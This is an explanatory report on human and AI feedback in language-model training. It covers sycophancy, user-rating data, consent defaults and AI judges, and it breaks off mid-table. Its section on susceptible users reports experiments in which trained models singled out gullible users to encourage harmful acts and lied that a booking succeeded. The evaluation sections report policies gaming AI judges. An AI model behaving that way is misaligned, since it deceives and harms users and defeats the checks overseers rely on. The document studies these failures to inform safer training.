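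The thumbs data in that study is also limited because people choose whether to rate a response, so rated conversations differ from ordinary ones. The mix of rated conversations can also change over time. As models make fewer basic errors, for example, people have fewer reasons to complain about broken code, so emotional conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. A laboratory could mistake that shift for a change in what its users want.

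### How strong the preference for agreement is

If people always preferred flattery, any feedback from them would be risky. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three public datasets of human comparisons. They had an AI judge rate how much each answer agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which people preferred the more agreeable one.

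| Dataset | Who judged | Gap overall | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd labellers, judging as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Labellers from five countries, in a study of differing values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

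The overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it was reasonable, since users are often right. The results in the last column are more worrying. In cases such as when someone writes that it was fine to read a partner's private messages because the partner had seemed distant, Chatbot Arena users tended to prefer the answer that took the writer's side, while Community Alignment labellers leaned slightly the other way. When more was at stake, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

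This fits the idea that people are easier to flatter when the question is their own than when it is a stranger's. The comparison can't prove it, because the three datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers.

A weak average preference for sycophantic answers can still have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to mistaken users are sycophantic, but half of its top-scoring answers are. Training that favours the top-scoring answers would push the sycophantic share from 20% towards 50%, even if sycophantic answers scored no better on average.

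Other evidence suggests that much of the flattery is present before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy after each training stage in three openly documented models. After SFT, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest later increases came in a stage that used verifiable rewards rather than preferences, when OLMo 3's rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

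Yang and colleagues studied models built from published datasets, so they didn't test the effect of adding a company's own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. But their results mean that removing those ratings would probably leave a good deal of sycophancy. Earlier findings conflict on which training stage causes sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one team found it in models before any fine-tuning, while a later attempt on OpenAI's base models didn't reproduce the result.

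Memory can add to the problem after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points. OpenAI had also suspected that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. A product that remembers its users may therefore flatter them more and receive more approval, which is then used in the next round of training.

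### Models that single out susceptible users

Users often reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, while paid labellers are usually anonymous to the model they judge. A model trained on users' reactions can therefore learn to treat people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

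In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Only gullible or overdependent users gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when these made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

An average over all users would hide this almost completely. If a model gives harmful advice to 2% of its users and good advice to the rest, a random check of 100 conversations would find about two bad ones, and the overall satisfaction score would look excellent. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, because they didn't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

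In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The team then used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of it, which was harder to detect. In the therapy setting, mixing in safety data improved scores on standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up to 75% of the training data.

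These results show what such training can produce, but not how often real products produce it. The simulated users were designed to reward harmful behaviour, and the training had no separate reward for helpfulness, such as Meta used. A laboratory should still test its model on conversations with people who seem lonely, dependent or unwell, and examine those results separately from the average.

### Signals that are harder to flatter

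A signal is more trustworthy when users have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. Clicking a heart on a bad answer has no consequences for the user, whereas a programmer who keeps a faulty edit will have to fix it later. Programmers can also try the code before deciding whether to keep it, so this signal rewards working code over a charming explanation.

Kept edits are still an imperfect sign of quality. A beginner may keep code with a security flaw because nothing visibly goes wrong, and an experienced programmer may delete good code because the project changed direction. Cursor found that a signal covering only the edits a model makes can also reward it for making fewer. The laboratory therefore needs to count the tasks the model avoided as well as those it completed.

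Later outcomes work best when they record what happened to the task, such as whether the customer contacted support again about the same problem or whether the airline had a booking under that name. The lie in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment would earn no reward if the reward came from the booking system's record instead of the user's reaction. For personal advice, a laboratory could ask people a week later how things turned out, but few would answer, and some would still be defending a decision they regret.

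Return visits are another later outcome, but they measure the user's attachment as much as the quality of the help. A user who got a complete answer may have no reason to come back that day, while one who has become dependent on the assistant will return often. Han and colleagues also found that long-term signals such as retention are difficult to predict from a single response, which makes them hard to train on.

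A laboratory whose only user feedback is thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can still use them more safely. It can send conversations with a thumbs-down to labellers, who can check whether the answer was wrong or just unwelcome. It can give reactions a small weight, as Meta did in its middle version, and refuse to release a model whose helpfulness or accuracy has fallen. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. That should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but discourage one in the middle, though they hadn't tried it.

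### Consent

Six major chatbot companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, trained their models on consumers' conversations by default, and some gave consumers no way to refuse. Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* (2025) reports these findings from an analysis of 28 of the companies' policy documents.

Anthropic was the last of the large chatbot companies to switch. It began asking for consumer chats in August 2025, with a prompt that had a large "Accept" button and a small sharing toggle already set to "on", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic forces users to choose*. Business customers were exempt. Anthropic can keep chats for up to five years if users share them, and for 30 days if they refuse. News Anyway's *AI Platform Privacy Risks Ranked* (2026) reports that the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 keeps the opt-out rule.

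The table shows the defaults for personal accounts. The first three rows come from Infobae's *Cómo evitar que ChatGPT, Claude y Gemini usen tus conversaciones para entrenar* (2026), which draws on the companies' help pages. The rest come from Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*.

| Service | Training on chats by default? | Can users refuse? | What to know |
|---|---|---|---|
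| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | A thumb up or down lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Claude | Yes, unless the user declines | Yes | Anthropic may still use chats flagged for safety, and keeps rated chats for up to five years |
| Gemini | Yes, for adults | Yes | Sending feedback can release a chat for training even with history off |
| Copilot | Yes for text, no for voice | Yes | Refusing covers only future conversations |
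| Grok | Yes | Yes | The default also covers the user's public posts on X |
| Meta AI | Yes | Not in the United States | People in the UK and EU can object through a form |

Whether users must opt in or opt out of sharing their data has a large effect on how much a laboratory gets. As an invented example, suppose 80% of users would leave data sharing on, but only 10% would turn it on themselves. To collect 100,000 hearts at Meta's rate, a laboratory would need 125 million messages under an opt-out rule and a billion under an opt-in rule. A company that wants user data would therefore prefer an opt-out rule.

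OpenAI's exception for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings makes its most useful conversations the easiest to collect. Someone who has turned training off may click thumbs-down to report a bad answer about a medical problem. That click lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation, though the user could reasonably expect it to cover only the answer.

Business accounts are usually exempt from having their data used for training. OpenAI excludes its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans by default, and Anthropic has separate terms for commercial customers. This protects companies' secrets, but it probably also removes much difficult professional work from the data. A laboratory that learns mostly from personal accounts will see more casual questions and fewer contracts or large software projects, so it may still have to pay specialists to judge that kind of work.

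Training can also involve people reading the chats. *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*, from Tom's Guide, reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all allow staff or contractors to review some conversations. Google's reviewers include outside suppliers, according to Infobae, and Google can keep a reviewed chat for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Companies say they remove identifying details, but an account of a workplace dispute can identify someone without naming them. If a lab sends its users' conversations to a data vendor for labelling, a breach at the vendor could expose them.

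## Replacing human judgements with AI judgements

An AI judge lets a laboratory collect judgements without a popular product or many paid labellers. A recent experiment spent equal amounts on human-labelled data and on data that AI models had written and judged. The AI data worked at least as well at every budget up to $1,000. It is harder to tell how much of that advantage came from the judging rather than from the answers being judged.

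### From written rules to training data

A typical pipeline has six steps:

1. People write down what makes one answer better than another, either as general principles or as a rubric for each kind of task.
2. A model writes two answers to each prompt.
3. Engineers remove duplicates and broken answers.
4. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. Some teams collect many verdicts per pair.
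5. Engineers drop the ties and train a reward model on the rest, or train the policy directly with DPO.
6. People label a sample of the same pairs, and engineers measure how often the judge agrees with them.

The wording of the labelling question matters a great deal. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to label German TikTok comments as hostile or not hostile to immigrants. When the instructions asked for one overall verdict, GPT-5.2 flagged comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile roughly 29 percentage points more often than human labellers did. Splitting the task into two questions, whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed those groups negatively, reduced the gap to less than one point. The split was originally meant to help the human labellers, who had agreed only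 slightly more often than chance on the single question.

A judge can give a probability instead of picking one answer. Suppose it gives answer A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. The average is 55%, so the reward model is trained to treat the pair as nearly a tie. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used this method at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, and their judge matched human choices on 78.0% of summary pairs. When they averaged 16 randomly varied verdicts in each order, agreement fell to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. The 32 verdicts per pair that Banerjee and colleagues bought may therefore have added cost with little gain in accuracy.

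Some methods skip the reward model. In another version of the Google experiment, the judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, so there was no reward model to go out of date. In 60% of comparisons, human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained the usual way with a judge of the same size. This method requires running the judge on every answer the policy generates. Scoring a million answers would cost about $310, based on the roughly $0.0003 that Banerjee and colleagues paid per verdict. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes how AI feedback has since spread from comparisons to evaluation and to rubric-based rewards for tasks without a checkable answer.

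### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmfulness. The training used a short list of written principles, called a constitution.

The first stage produced example answers for SFT. A model trained only to be helpful replied to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The engineers then instructed the model to criticise its reply according to one of 16 principles and to rewrite the reply. They repeated this four times for each prompt, picking a principle at random each time, and trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

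In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts, and a judge picked the less harmful one, again using a randomly chosen principle. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

People still did much of the work. They supplied 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, 42,496 of the harmful prompts, the principles, and the worked examples for the AI judge. They also made about 18,400 comparisons to evaluate the finished models. The model that wrote the criticisms had learned to be helpful from human feedback.

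Crowd labellers found the new models less harmful than models trained entirely on human feedback, at a given level of helpfulness. The new models also explained their objections, whereas the older ones often gave a stock refusal. However, the comparison was uneven because the evaluation used a different standard from the one the older models were trained on. When Anthropic collected its human harmlessness data, it asked labellers to pick the less harmful answer, which probably rewarded evasiveness. For the evaluation, it told labellers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

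The result is better evidence about how quickly a laboratory can change its standards for harm than about whether an AI judges harm better than a person. After rewriting a principle, the laboratory can run the AI judge again. At the prices given earlier, relabelling 182,831 pairs would cost about $1,900 with an AI judge and about $238,000 with people.

When Anthropic trained its model for too long, the model became harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. Anthropic rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. The AI judge also became overconfident when it reasoned step by step before choosing, giving probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60% made the trained model's answers less extreme.

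### Human and AI judgements of the same pairs

Lee and colleagues compared AI feedback with human feedback on equal terms, which Bai and colleagues hadn't done. They took existing sets of human comparisons, had a large Google model judge the same pairs, and trained one policy on each set of labels. Human evaluators then compared both policies with a model trained only with SFT. For harmlessness, the evaluators rated each answer separately, because many answers were equally safe. The figures in brackets adjust for answer length.

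| Measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against SFT | 71% (59%) | 73% (61%) |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against SFT | 63% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| Harmless dialogue: share of answers rated harmless | 88% (91%) | 76% (78%) |

The SFT model's answers were harmless 64% of the time. In direct comparisons on the first two tasks, evaluators showed no significant preference between AI and human feedback.

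The tie is surprising because the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. On helpful dialogue, they matched people 67.8% of the time, against 76.0% for those trained on human labels. A reward model can apparently miss many individual choices and still improve the policy. A less accurate reward model can even produce a better policy than a more accurate one. Two versions of the AI judge's instructions produced labels that matched people 76.1% and 78.0% of the time. The reward model trained on the 78.0% labels was the less accurate of the two, yet evaluators preferred its policy's summaries 59% of the time.

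Lee and colleagues note that the AI judge's 78% agreement with human labellers compares well with the 73–77% agreement among people on the same dataset. The comparison favours the AI judge because they measured its agreement only on summary pairs where the labeller had expressed high confidence, which are easier to judge.

Both policies in this experiment learned from the same number of judgements, but a laboratory with a fixed budget can buy many more judgements from an AI than from people.

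### The same money on each side

Banerjee and colleagues matched the spending instead. They trained three small open models (OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on helpfulness and on summarising Reddit posts, using SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on the pairs. They trained every version twice with different random samples. To measure quality, they had an AI judge compare the model's answers on 2,048 test prompts with reference answers from existing datasets.

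At $1.30 per human comparison and about one cent per synthetic helpfulness pair, the same budget bought very different amounts of data.

| Budget | Human comparisons | Synthetic helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | About 9,800 |
| $400 | 307 | About 39,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | About 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested |

At every budget tried with both kinds of data, synthetic data matched or outperformed human data. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars spent for helpfulness and the first $100 for summaries.

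Spending more on synthetic data then brought little benefit and sometimes did harm. When the budget reached $1,000, OLMo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. This share is easy to measure and usually moved in the opposite direction to the win rate, so engineers can use a sharp rise as a warning to run a full evaluation. The plateau probably occurred because the data lacked variety, since a single 8-billion-parameter model wrote all of it and a single judge labelled it.

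Models trained on up to $1,000 worth of human data from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset stayed close to their untrained baselines on helpfulness. With $13,000 worth, Llama and Qwen passed the best result from synthetic data, but OLMo didn't.

On summaries, human data didn't catch up with synthetic data for any of the models. Llama reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data, against 72% with synthetic data. Qwen was already fairly good at summarising, but its win rate dropped from 41% to 20% after $300 of human comparisons, returned to its starting level at about $7,800, and reached 53% at $15,600. A small amount of unfamiliar data may have disrupted Qwen's existing skill without being enough to teach it a better one.

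### Why synthetic data won

The human summaries came from a collection that OpenAI published in 2020. The test measured how often a model's summary beat the preferred summary from that collection. A model that imitated the preferred summaries perfectly would win about half the time. DPO can raise the win rate above that, but the human-trained models won only 53% and 59% of the time. A newer model wrote the synthetic summaries, so the models trained on them learned from better examples.

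Banerjee and colleagues compared whole datasets, so the answers differed as well as the judges. When Lee and colleagues had people and an AI judge the same summaries, the policies trained on the two sets of judgements performed equally well. Together, the experiments suggest that synthetic data did better mainly because there was more of it and its answers were better, not because the AI was a better judge. A laboratory could get some of the same benefit by paying people to compare answers from a modern model.

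The experiment also omitted on-policy human feedback, the kind that laboratories value most, because all the human comparisons came from existing datasets. The synthetic answers weren't strictly on-policy either, although a model closely related to Llama generated them. Unlike Meta with Llama 2, the team didn't collect feedback in repeated rounds.

The evaluation also used an AI judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b compared the answers, while Qwen-3-32B had labelled the training pairs. Using different models reduces the risk of a judge rewarding its own choices, but both received very similar criteria for summaries. The evaluation judge was also told to prefer a shorter, well-formatted summary to an overlong one. This may have helped the models trained on synthetic summaries, which wrote 92 tokens on average, compared with 213 for those trained on human-labelled ones.

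Two of the researchers checked the AI judge's decisions on only 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, one agreed with the judge 72% of the time and the other 76%, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with the judge 78% and 66% of the time, but with each other only 60%, which is little better than chance. With 50 comparisons, the margin of error on each figure is about 12 percentage points, so the check would reveal a very poor judge but not a moderately biased one.

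Human data could also overtake synthetic data on helpfulness anywhere between $1,000 and $13,000, because the team tested no human budget in that range on that task. The dollar figures depend on the assumed price. At least three people judged each HelpSteer3 pair, so at $1.30 per judgement, commissioning 10,000 such pairs would cost at least $39,000, which would make the comparison more favourable to synthetic data.

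Finally, the models were small, and the team updated only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. A stronger generator might increase the maximum gain from synthetic data, but a policy much better than an 8-billion-parameter model might gain less from the data that model generates. The safest conclusion is that a team with a few hundred dollars to train a small model should start with synthetic data, though the experiment can't show what a large laboratory with a few million dollars should do.

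### Human data of different quality

All three models scored below their untrained baselines after training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which infers human preferences from Reddit scores. SHP counts a comment as better than another on the same post if it scored higher despite appearing later. Banerjee and colleagues had already restricted the data to four question-and-answer forums, kept one pair per post, and required the preferred comment to have more than twice the other's score.

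They mainly blame the votes, which reward humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, but the comments may be just as much to blame. Lee and colleagues also tried SHP, and after they adjusted for length, neither human nor AI labels improved the policy much. If the votes were the only problem, replacing them with an AI judge's verdicts should have helped. Forum votes can still be useful for training a reward model, as the WorldPM experiments with Stack Exchange showed. In SFT, however, the policy imitates the winning comments, and even good Reddit comments are often unsuitable as answers from an assistant.

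The results for a third human source, Anthropic's helpfulness data, are harder to assess because the paper contradicts itself. In the main text, Banerjee and colleagues report that models trained on this data scored between those trained on HelpSteer3 and SHP. In the appendix, they say they used it only for evaluation and as a template for the synthetic conversations. They also list only two human sources there when comparing the length of helpfulness answers. The contrast between HelpSteer3 and SHP doesn't depend on this, but the Anthropic result shouldn't be relied on much until the team resolves the contradiction.

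### Combining people and AI

Mixing the two kinds of data at random didn't help. Banerjee and colleagues spent $13,000 on mixtures, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human data. Even at 95%, synthetic pairs outnumbered human ones by nearly seven to one. Almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama's summaries, the mixtures won 52–56% of the time, below both the all-human and all-synthetic results. Lee and colleagues also found no gain from training a reward model on both human and AI labels.

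A more promising approach is to give people only the pairs where their judgement is most useful. Miranda and colleagues developed an early version called HyPER (hybrid preference routing). According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), HyPER predicts how well a reward model would perform under different divisions of labour between people and AI, then picks the one predicted to work best. Miranda and colleagues tested it on reward models and best-of-n, but not on DPO or reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper's method trains the policy with DPO. People judge selected comparisons, an AI judge handles the rest, and the evaluation covers how well the trained policy serves people with different preferences.

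In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one AI model labels all the data, a second estimates the chance that each label is wrong, and people check the labels most likely to be wrong. On most of the test datasets, models trained on the resulting data came within 2% of models trained on human labels alone, while using up to 90% less human labour. But the tasks, such as naming the object in a photo, had right answers. Wrong labels are probably easier to spot in such tasks than in comparisons of two pieces of personal advice.

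Selecting the right AI labels for human review corrects more errors for the same money. Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs and gets 2,000 wrong, and the laboratory can spend $5,000 on human review, which covers 1,000 pairs at $5 each. If it picks pairs at random, the reviewers will find about 200 mistakes, and the error rate will fall from 20% to 18%. If it selects better and 60% of the pairs it picks are wrong, they will find 600, and the error rate will fall to 14%.

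Selecting which examples to label doesn't always work well. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos found large savings from it in a simulation, but Hakimi and colleagues tried four ways of choosing which comments to label, and none reliably beat random choice. Hakimi's team had already used an AI model to remove irrelevant comments, which may have left less to gain from selection.

They also trained small classifiers on either human or AI labels. Classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2–14% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 11–30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for those trained on labels from the open model Qwen3.5. If a laboratory asks people to review only low-confidence cases, they will miss these mistakes.

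A laboratory can protect itself by reserving part of the human budget for random pairs. If people review 800 suspicious pairs and 200 random ones, the random sample provides an estimate of how often the AI judge is wrong on pairs that looked safe, as well as data for correcting its bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, mentions recent methods that combine plentiful but biased AI labels with a little good human data, with mathematical guarantees about when the combination recovers human preferences.

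### Where AI judges go wrong

Position bias was common in the Google experiment. The largest judge picked the same position on 18% of pairs after the answers swapped places, and the smallest did so on 56%. When the largest judge made this mistake, it nearly always favoured the first answer, while the smallest nearly always favoured the second. Those models date from 2023, so a current judge may do better. Engineers can easily check this by running each pair in both orders and counting how often the preferred answer changes.

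Length is harder to deal with because people also tend to prefer longer answers, as the Stack Exchange votes showed. A judge that copied human choices perfectly would copy this preference, and earlier research cited by Banerjee and colleagues found that judges often exaggerate it. However, a preference for length can't explain the helpfulness result, because the models trained on synthetic data usually won with shorter answers, which averaged 82 tokens against 288 for the models trained on HelpSteer3.

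A laboratory can measure an AI judge's length bias by having people and the judge label the same few hundred pairs of answers. If people pick the longer answer 55% of the time and the judge picks it 70% of the time, the judge is biased towards longer answers. The laboratory can then instruct the judge to ignore length, or balance the training set so that the longer answer wins about as often as it does with people.

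A judge may also favour answers written in its own style. The risk is greatest when one model writes the answers, judges them and evaluates the result, because the policy could drift towards that model's habits while every score improves. In a related test of how well models spot mistakes in labels, Lin and colleagues found that the best critic was usually a different model from the one that had written the labels, although models checking their own work came close. Using a judge from another company is therefore a sensible and inexpensive precaution, but judges from different companies may still favour similar answers.

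Changing the judge also does little about blind spots that many models share. Hakimi and colleagues tested two models, each with two set-ups. All four combinations labelled comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. Comments on this topic tend to combine words about borders with negative language, whatever the writer's view of immigrants. Collecting more votes from models probably wouldn't have helped, just as more votes don't fix a bias that human labellers share. Sending people only the cases where two models disagree would have missed the problem.

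The border-control comments had little effect on the overall results. Classifiers trained on about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 still beat those trained on 3,800 human labels in three out of four cases, and the AI labels cost about a tenth as much. A laboratory could reasonably choose the AI labels based on the average result, but people whose harmless comments about border policy were removed from a website would disagree with that choice.

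### Where people still add most

People are most useful when nobody has yet written down what a good answer looks like. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that human feedback suits intuitions that are easy to draw out of people but hard to turn into rules. For example, the principles for Anthropic's overtrained model didn't mention answers that reassured every user that they were "valued" until people read some and found them irritating. Once the team had put the complaint into words, the AI judge could apply it to thousands of pairs of answers. It makes sense to have people judge the first few hundred cases of a new problem, discuss their disagreements, and turn the result into a rubric.

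An AI judge may also lack specialist knowledge, which a clearer rubric won't supply. A judge that doesn't know about a drug interaction can't penalise an answer for ignoring it. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment. The money saved by using AI judges elsewhere can help pay for those experts. With $50,000, a laboratory could have an AI judge label 100,000 ordinary pairs for about $1,000 and still afford more than 800 comparisons by doctors at $60 each.

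An AI judge that gives one verdict per comment hides people's disagreement about contested values. In the TikTok study, pairs of labellers agreed more than 90% of the time on clear-cut topics but only 56–69% of the time on contested ones. People's own answers can also be unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the least consistent labellers changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. An AI judge matched to the raw majority would therefore copy partly accidental answers. A laboratory should first ask the same people again, or reword the question, to find out which of their opinions are stable.

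People also have to check the AI judge, and more carefully than they usually do. To interpret a judge's 75% agreement with people, a laboratory has to know how often people agree with one another. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers don't report this figure in their methods. High agreement can also be misleading. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, two AI judges agreed on 84% of helpfulness comparisons, but they would have agreed on about 71% by chance, presumably because both picked the trained model's answer most of the time.

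A reasonable check would use 500 pairs, with two people labelling each. At $5 per judgement, this costs $5,000 and reduces the margin of error on agreement from about 12 percentage points to 4. The laboratory should report results by topic, since an average can hide a problem like the border-control comments. It should also repeat the check on new answers as the policy improves, because a judge that can distinguish bad answers from decent ones may still confuse decent answers with excellent ones.

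## Checking whether the feedback improved the model

A model usually improves over the months when a laboratory is buying feedback, but the feedback may not be the reason, because engineers often change the training code, the example answers and the base model in the same period. To find out what one batch of comparisons contributed, they can run an ablation, as described earlier, changing only that batch. This requires an extra training run, and comparing the two models properly can cost more than the batch did.

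### A test with and without the batch

1. Before the data arrives, the laboratory writes down what it will measure, on which prompts, and the smallest gain that would justify the price. If it decides afterwards and looks at 20 measures, it can expect about one to pass the usual 5% test by luck, even if the batch did nothing.
2. Engineers train two models from the same starting point for the same number of steps, and only one gets the new batch. A third model, trained on AI judgements of the same answers, would show whether the human judgements were worth their higher price.
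3. They repeat each run with a different random seed, because two runs on identical data produce slightly different models.
4. The models answer prompts that the engineers kept out of training. People who didn't label the batch compare the answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which.
5. The laboratory reports helpfulness, accuracy, safety and sycophancy separately, each with its margin of error.

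The blind win rate measures helpfulness. To measure accuracy, the laboratory needs questions with known answers. For safety, it should count both harmful answers to dangerous requests and refusals of harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would give no harmful answers. A simple test for sycophancy is to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answer shifts towards the mistake.

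Averaging these measures into one score can hide losses that outweigh the gains. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) mentions an experiment in which training five models to be warmer increased their factual errors and their agreement with false beliefs. The average might still go up if users like the warmth.

An AI judge needs a blind check too. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes one in which three researchers rated 150 responses without seeing the model, the training step or the judge's score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judge scored 0.786 and the researchers 0.807. The judge seemed to rate some kinds of response as less harmful than the researchers did, so the team used its scores to track changes during training, not to measure absolute levels of harm.

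### How many test comparisons

If g is the true win rate minus 50%, written as a fraction, the number of comparisons needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / g².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, and 0.25 is the variance of an even two-way choice. For a win rate of 52%, g is 0.02 and n is 4,900. The table shows the cost of these comparisons with people and with an AI judge. The AI judge sees each pair in both orders, at roughly $0.0003 per verdict, the price Banerjee and colleagues paid.

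| True win rate | Comparisons | People at $1.30 | People at $5 | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | $255 | $980 | $0.12 |
| 55% | 784 | $1,019 | $3,920 | $0.50 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $6,370 | $24,500 | $3 |
| 51% | 19,600 | $25,480 | $98,000 | $12 |

The comparisons have to be independent, which in practice means using a different prompt for each. Ten labellers judging 490 prompts also make 4,900 comparisons, but verdicts on the same prompt tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.1, the set is equivalent to only about 2,600 independent comparisons. Labellers' mistakes further increase the number of comparisons needed. If a quarter of the verdicts are wrong at random, a true preference of 52% is measured as 51%, and the test needs 19,600 comparisons.

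A small laboratory may be unable to detect the gains from the feedback it buys. The earlier pilot had 4,000 comparisons at $9 each, with a gain of two points of win rate per doubling of the comparisons. Another $5,000 would buy about 556 comparisons and should add just under 0.4 points. Detecting a gain that small takes about 139,000 test comparisons, which would cost about $181,000 at $1.30 each.

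A small laboratory would probably test its model on only a few hundred comparisons. With 500, it would have about a 15% chance of detecting a true win rate of 52%. The measured win rate would have to reach about 54.4% to count as significant, so any significant gain the laboratory found would be at least double the true gain of two percentage points.

It is better to save up several batches and test them together, or to test on the narrow task that the data was meant to improve, where the gain should be larger. Questions with known answers also help because a program can mark them without labellers. If the old and new models get the same result on 900 of 1,000 questions, and only the new one is right on 60 and only the old one on 40, accuracy has risen by two percentage points, though the evidence for that gain is borderline.

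### Circular evaluation

An AI judge can make 4,900 comparisons for $3, which can remove most of the random error from a test but not the judge's own bias. Suppose the judge that labelled the training data favours answers that end with a bulleted summary. The policy learns to add one, and the same judge then picks the new model's answers 60% of the time, while people notice no improvement. Running the test on 100,000 prompts would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

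In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated a large OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true standard, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and used those judges to train policies. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the policies' scores from those judges kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. When the small judges reasoned first, the policies also scored very well with gpt-oss-120b.

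The team then read the answers and found that the policies had learned a formula that AI judges favoured but that didn't involve doing the task. One policy, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Arena-Hard benchmark and ranked above much stronger models.

Arena-Hard's judge, GPT-4.1, had played no part in the training, so using a separate judge does not guarantee a reliable score. However, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, and the reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so the test was less independent than it looks. Anyone using an AI judge's score to evaluate a feedback purchase should read a few dozen of the highest-scoring answers before trusting the score.

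### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model because the judge, or a related model, generated its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They used SFT to train a separate student model on each set of answers, then had all three original models judge the students against one another on two benchmarks.

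The leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average it gets from both teachers in the pair. If GPT-4o prefers its own student 62% of the time and Gemini prefers that student 38% of the time, the average is 50%, and the score is 24% because 62 is 24% more than 50. The team averages this score over the two students. The table gives results for students built on Mistral 7B with data from GPT-4o and Gemini.

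| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
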